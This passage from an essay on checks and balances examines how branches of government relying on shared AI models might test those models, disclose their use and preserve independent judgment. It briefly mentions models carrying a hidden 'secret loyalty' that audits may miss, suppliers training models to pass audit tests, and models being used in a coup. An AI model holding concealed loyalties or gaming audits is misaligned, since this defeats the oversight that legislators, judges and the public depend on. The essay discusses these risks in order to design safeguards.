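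American law now works almost the other way around. A president can renew an emergency every year on his own, but Congress needs two thirds of both chambers to end it over his veto. That is why the votes against Trump's emergency tariffs achieved little.

South Africa's 1996 constitution has a milder version of Ackerman's rule. It requires 60% of the National Assembly to extend a state of emergency a second time. Until 2019, the African National Congress held more than 60% of the seats and could have met this threshold alone. When Covid arrived in 2020, the government used a disaster law instead, and a minister extended the powers under that law month after month for two years without a vote in parliament. A strict rule for one kind of emergency power may lead a government to use another kind.

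Supermajority requirements make agreement more informative because some of the people who agree have different loyalties. By analogy, agreement between two bodies that use AI would mean more if their models made different mistakes. A court could choose a different model from the one the legislature uses. Rival companies' models share many errors, however, so buying from another supplier may not achieve much. The court would have to test which models fail on different cases.

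The most independent model may also be a weaker one, but using it for one of two checks can still catch more flaws. Suppose the best model misses 10% of serious flaws in bills, and a rival misses 20%, including 70% of the flaws the best model misses. If a committee and a court both rely fully on the best model, 10% of flaws get past both. If the court switches to the rival, 7% do.

But if the committee belongs to the president's party and ignores the flaws it finds, the court is the only working check, and switching models doubles the share of flaws it misses, from 10% to 20%. Using different models therefore helps most when both bodies are willing to act. A court that fears it is the only check would do better to use both models, which would cut the share it misses to 7% but take more time and produce more false alarms.

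Giving the same model different instructions is cheaper than using a model with different weaknesses. A court could tell it to look for reasons to strike a law down, while a ministry asks it to improve the draft. But the experiments with opposed roles suggest only a modest benefit, so this is a poor replacement for a different model.

### Civil servants and first judgments

Neal Katyal, the lead lawyer for the detainee in *Hamdan*, thought Congress would often fail to check the president. In *Toward Internal Separation of Powers* (Katyal, 2006), he therefore proposed building checks into the executive branch. He wanted agencies to have overlapping duties, so that the State and Defense Departments, for example, would have to persuade each other. He also wanted civil servants to have enough job protection to expose wrongdoing. His model was the State Department's Dissent Channel, through which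 diplomats anywhere can send objections to the department's leaders.

Katyal also wanted a neutral official to settle legal disputes between agencies. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel does this now, but it is run by political appointees and also advises the president. Katyal listed several of its opinions after September 11 that the Supreme Court contradicted, including those on military commissions and on detaining citizens. His proposed Director of Adjudication would decide disputes without advising the president. The president could still overrule the director, but he would have to reject an unwelcome ruling instead of getting a convenient one from his own adviser.

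The office's record supports Katyal's view that an adviser makes a poor judge. It does not show that a neutral director would have decided better, or that the president would have listened. The Dissent Channel's record is also mixed. About a thousand diplomats used it to oppose Trump's travel ban in January 2017. The White House told them to accept the policy or leave, and the ban stood until judges halted it.

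Evidence from other countries supports only part of Katyal's case for a professional civil service. In a 2012 comparison of 52 countries, Carl Dahlström, Victor Lapuente and Jan Teorell found less corruption where governments hired officials on merit, but secure careers made no significant difference. However, protected officials might also expose abuses other than corruption.

A president can also remove many of these protections. In February 2026 the Trump administration issued a rule that would make an estimated 50,000 career employees easier to fire and end their right to appeal to an independent board, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026). The president decides which posts to include. Agencies, not an independent office, will handle claims that they punished whistleblowers. Trump has since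 signed an order removing the protections, as Law360's *Trump Signs Order Stripping 'Policy' Employee Protections* reports.

The administration's reasons deserve to be taken seriously. Luhby (2026), in *Trump administration plans to reclassify 50,000 federal workers*, reports that the administration justifies the rule by saying that supervisors have great difficulty removing employees for poor performance or misconduct, and that some employees deliberately subvert the president's directives. Voters elect a president partly to change policy, and they have no vote on a career official who blocks it. Opponents expect politically motivated firings. A president can use the same power for both purposes, and it is hard to know in advance how a president will use it.

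The administration has also dismissed protected employees, arguing that Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president executive power, overrides the civil service law. A full federal appeals court agreed in June 2026 to hear a challenge to such firings (Wagner 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). In October a trial judge, Jesse Furman, held that such firings violated both the law and the separation of powers (Wagner 2026, *Judge*).

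Fontana proposes putting opponents inside the cabinet. His precedent is South Africa's interim constitution, which let any party with at least 80 of the National Assembly's 400 seats name a deputy president. In 1994 Nelson Mandela's party won 252 seats and F.W. de Klerk's won 82, so de Klerk became a deputy president under Mandela, where he argued against some of Mandela's policies on language and education. De Klerk's party left the government in 1996, and the final constitution dropped the rule.

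Fontana would require a US president to appoint opponents, but only under unified government, which answers some of the worry about deadlock. The president could choose agreeable opponents and dismiss difficult ones, which would help him govern but weaken the check. It is also uncertain whether Congress could impose such a requirement by statute. If a president ever steered agencies with a single AI model, an opposition appointee might be most useful in the office that writes the model's instructions, where she could at least see them.

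A closer counterpart to Katyal's protected civil servant is an official who commits to a view before seeing the model's answer. A judge's clerk could write two or three sentences on whether a clause is lawful, save them with a time stamp, and only then consult the AI system. The record would show if the clerk later changed her mind, and a court could use such records to find out how often its staff abandon their own answers.

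Some experimental evidence supports this order of work. In a 2021 study of decisions about healthier meals, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the design made them think first, for example by deciding before they saw the advice. Participants gave the worst ratings to the most effective designs. Busy aides would probably dislike them too, and might write something careless to reach the model sooner. Managers would also have to protect staff who disagreed with the model, or staff would soon learn to record vague first opinions.

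### Unclear statutes and disclosure

Levinson and Pildes also suggested that judges read unclear statutes against executive power when one party controls both elected branches. A president who wanted a disputed power would then need Congress to grant it explicitly. A united party might grant it quickly, as it did after *Hamdan*, but its members would have to vote for it in public, and the opposition could campaign against them.

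The Supreme Court did something similar in *Ex parte Endo* (1944), when Democrats held the presidency and both chambers. Mitsuye Endo, a Japanese American whose loyalty the government did not dispute, challenged her detention in a camp. The Court found that neither the president's order nor Congress's statute clearly allowed the government to detain loyal citizens, and it ruled that she must go free. So judges can use this method against a united government even in wartime. But the ruling came almost two and a half years after Endo filed her case in July 1942.

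If a rule depends on party control, it is unclear whether control should be measured when Congress passes a statute or when a court interprets it. In *Hamdi*, for example, government was divided when Congress passed the resolution and unified when the Court ruled, so the rule would have applied only if the date of the ruling mattered. Using that date would also mean that the same words could change meaning after each election.

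The Supreme Court has since become stricter with all administrations. In *Loper Bright* (2024) it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. This avoids the problem of timing, but it also limits presidents who already face a hostile Congress.

Katyal suggested that courts should defer to a president's reading of international law only if it had survived real checks inside the executive. By analogy, a judge could give less weight to agreement between an agency and a congressional committee if both had relied on the same AI model for the disputed point, and more if someone had worked through the text independently.

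To apply this test, a judge would need to know what each body had done. A useful disclosure would include the model and its version, the question and documents the staff supplied, and who checked the answer. Judge Padilla's ruling in Colombia disclosed some of this, but Schneier and Sanders observed that other judges may have no duty to do so.

Full disclosure would have drawbacks. A clerk who expects lawyers to read her questions may stop asking naive ones, or ask them on her own phone. Courts also need to keep drafts private while judges are still deciding. As a compromise, courts could publish a short statement with each final decision and keep the full record for an inspector or an appeals court.

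### Outside tests and unaided readers

An audit office could test the models that several branches share. It could plant flaws in realistic bills, such as a definition that turns a 14-day detention power into an indefinite one, and publish the kinds of flaw each model missed. Legislators and judges would then know which passages to read for themselves. The office would have to repeat the tests after major updates. It would also have to keep its examples secret so that suppliers couldn't train their models to pass. Even careful tests of a model's answers may miss a secret loyalty to a person or group.

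A legislature could also have staff read a few randomly chosen bills without AI. Suppose a shared model misses a serious flaw in 20 of 1,000 bills, and staff read 50 of them unaided. If they notice such a flaw 70% of the time, they have about a 51% chance of finding at least one of the 20. One discovery could expose a blind spot that affects many other bills. Random choice matters because a minority that relies on the same model may not know which bills need a closer look. The readings would also help staff keep the skills that Mexico's Congress lost.

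Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose a much broader change. They would treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, with checks and balances among the four. They argue that AI already makes important decisions, for example about job applicants and loans, and holds several kinds of power, including power over what people know. They do not claim that these systems are persons.

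This approach would help lawyers see a model's influence on several branches at once. But a model working inside a legislature, a ministry and a court is not a separate body that those institutions can counterbalance. Calling it an actor may also draw attention away from the company or leader who controls it.

Parra-Orlandoni and her coauthors are more persuasive about timing. They cite an MIT mapping project which found that AI rules concentrate on late stages such as deployment and monitoring, by which point design choices are hard to undo. That is a good reason to test a model before three branches depend on it.

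Testing can also shift power instead of limiting it. Hadshar points out that audits for secret loyalties might stop a company from staging a coup, but might also stop a well-intentioned company from disabling its models when a government tried to seize power with them. Similarly, if the executive ran the only testing office, it could influence which models Congress and the courts trusted. A partial remedy, suggested by Katyal's overlapping agencies, is to let each branch commission its own tests and publish the results. The branches would pay for some work three times and sometimes get contradictory results.
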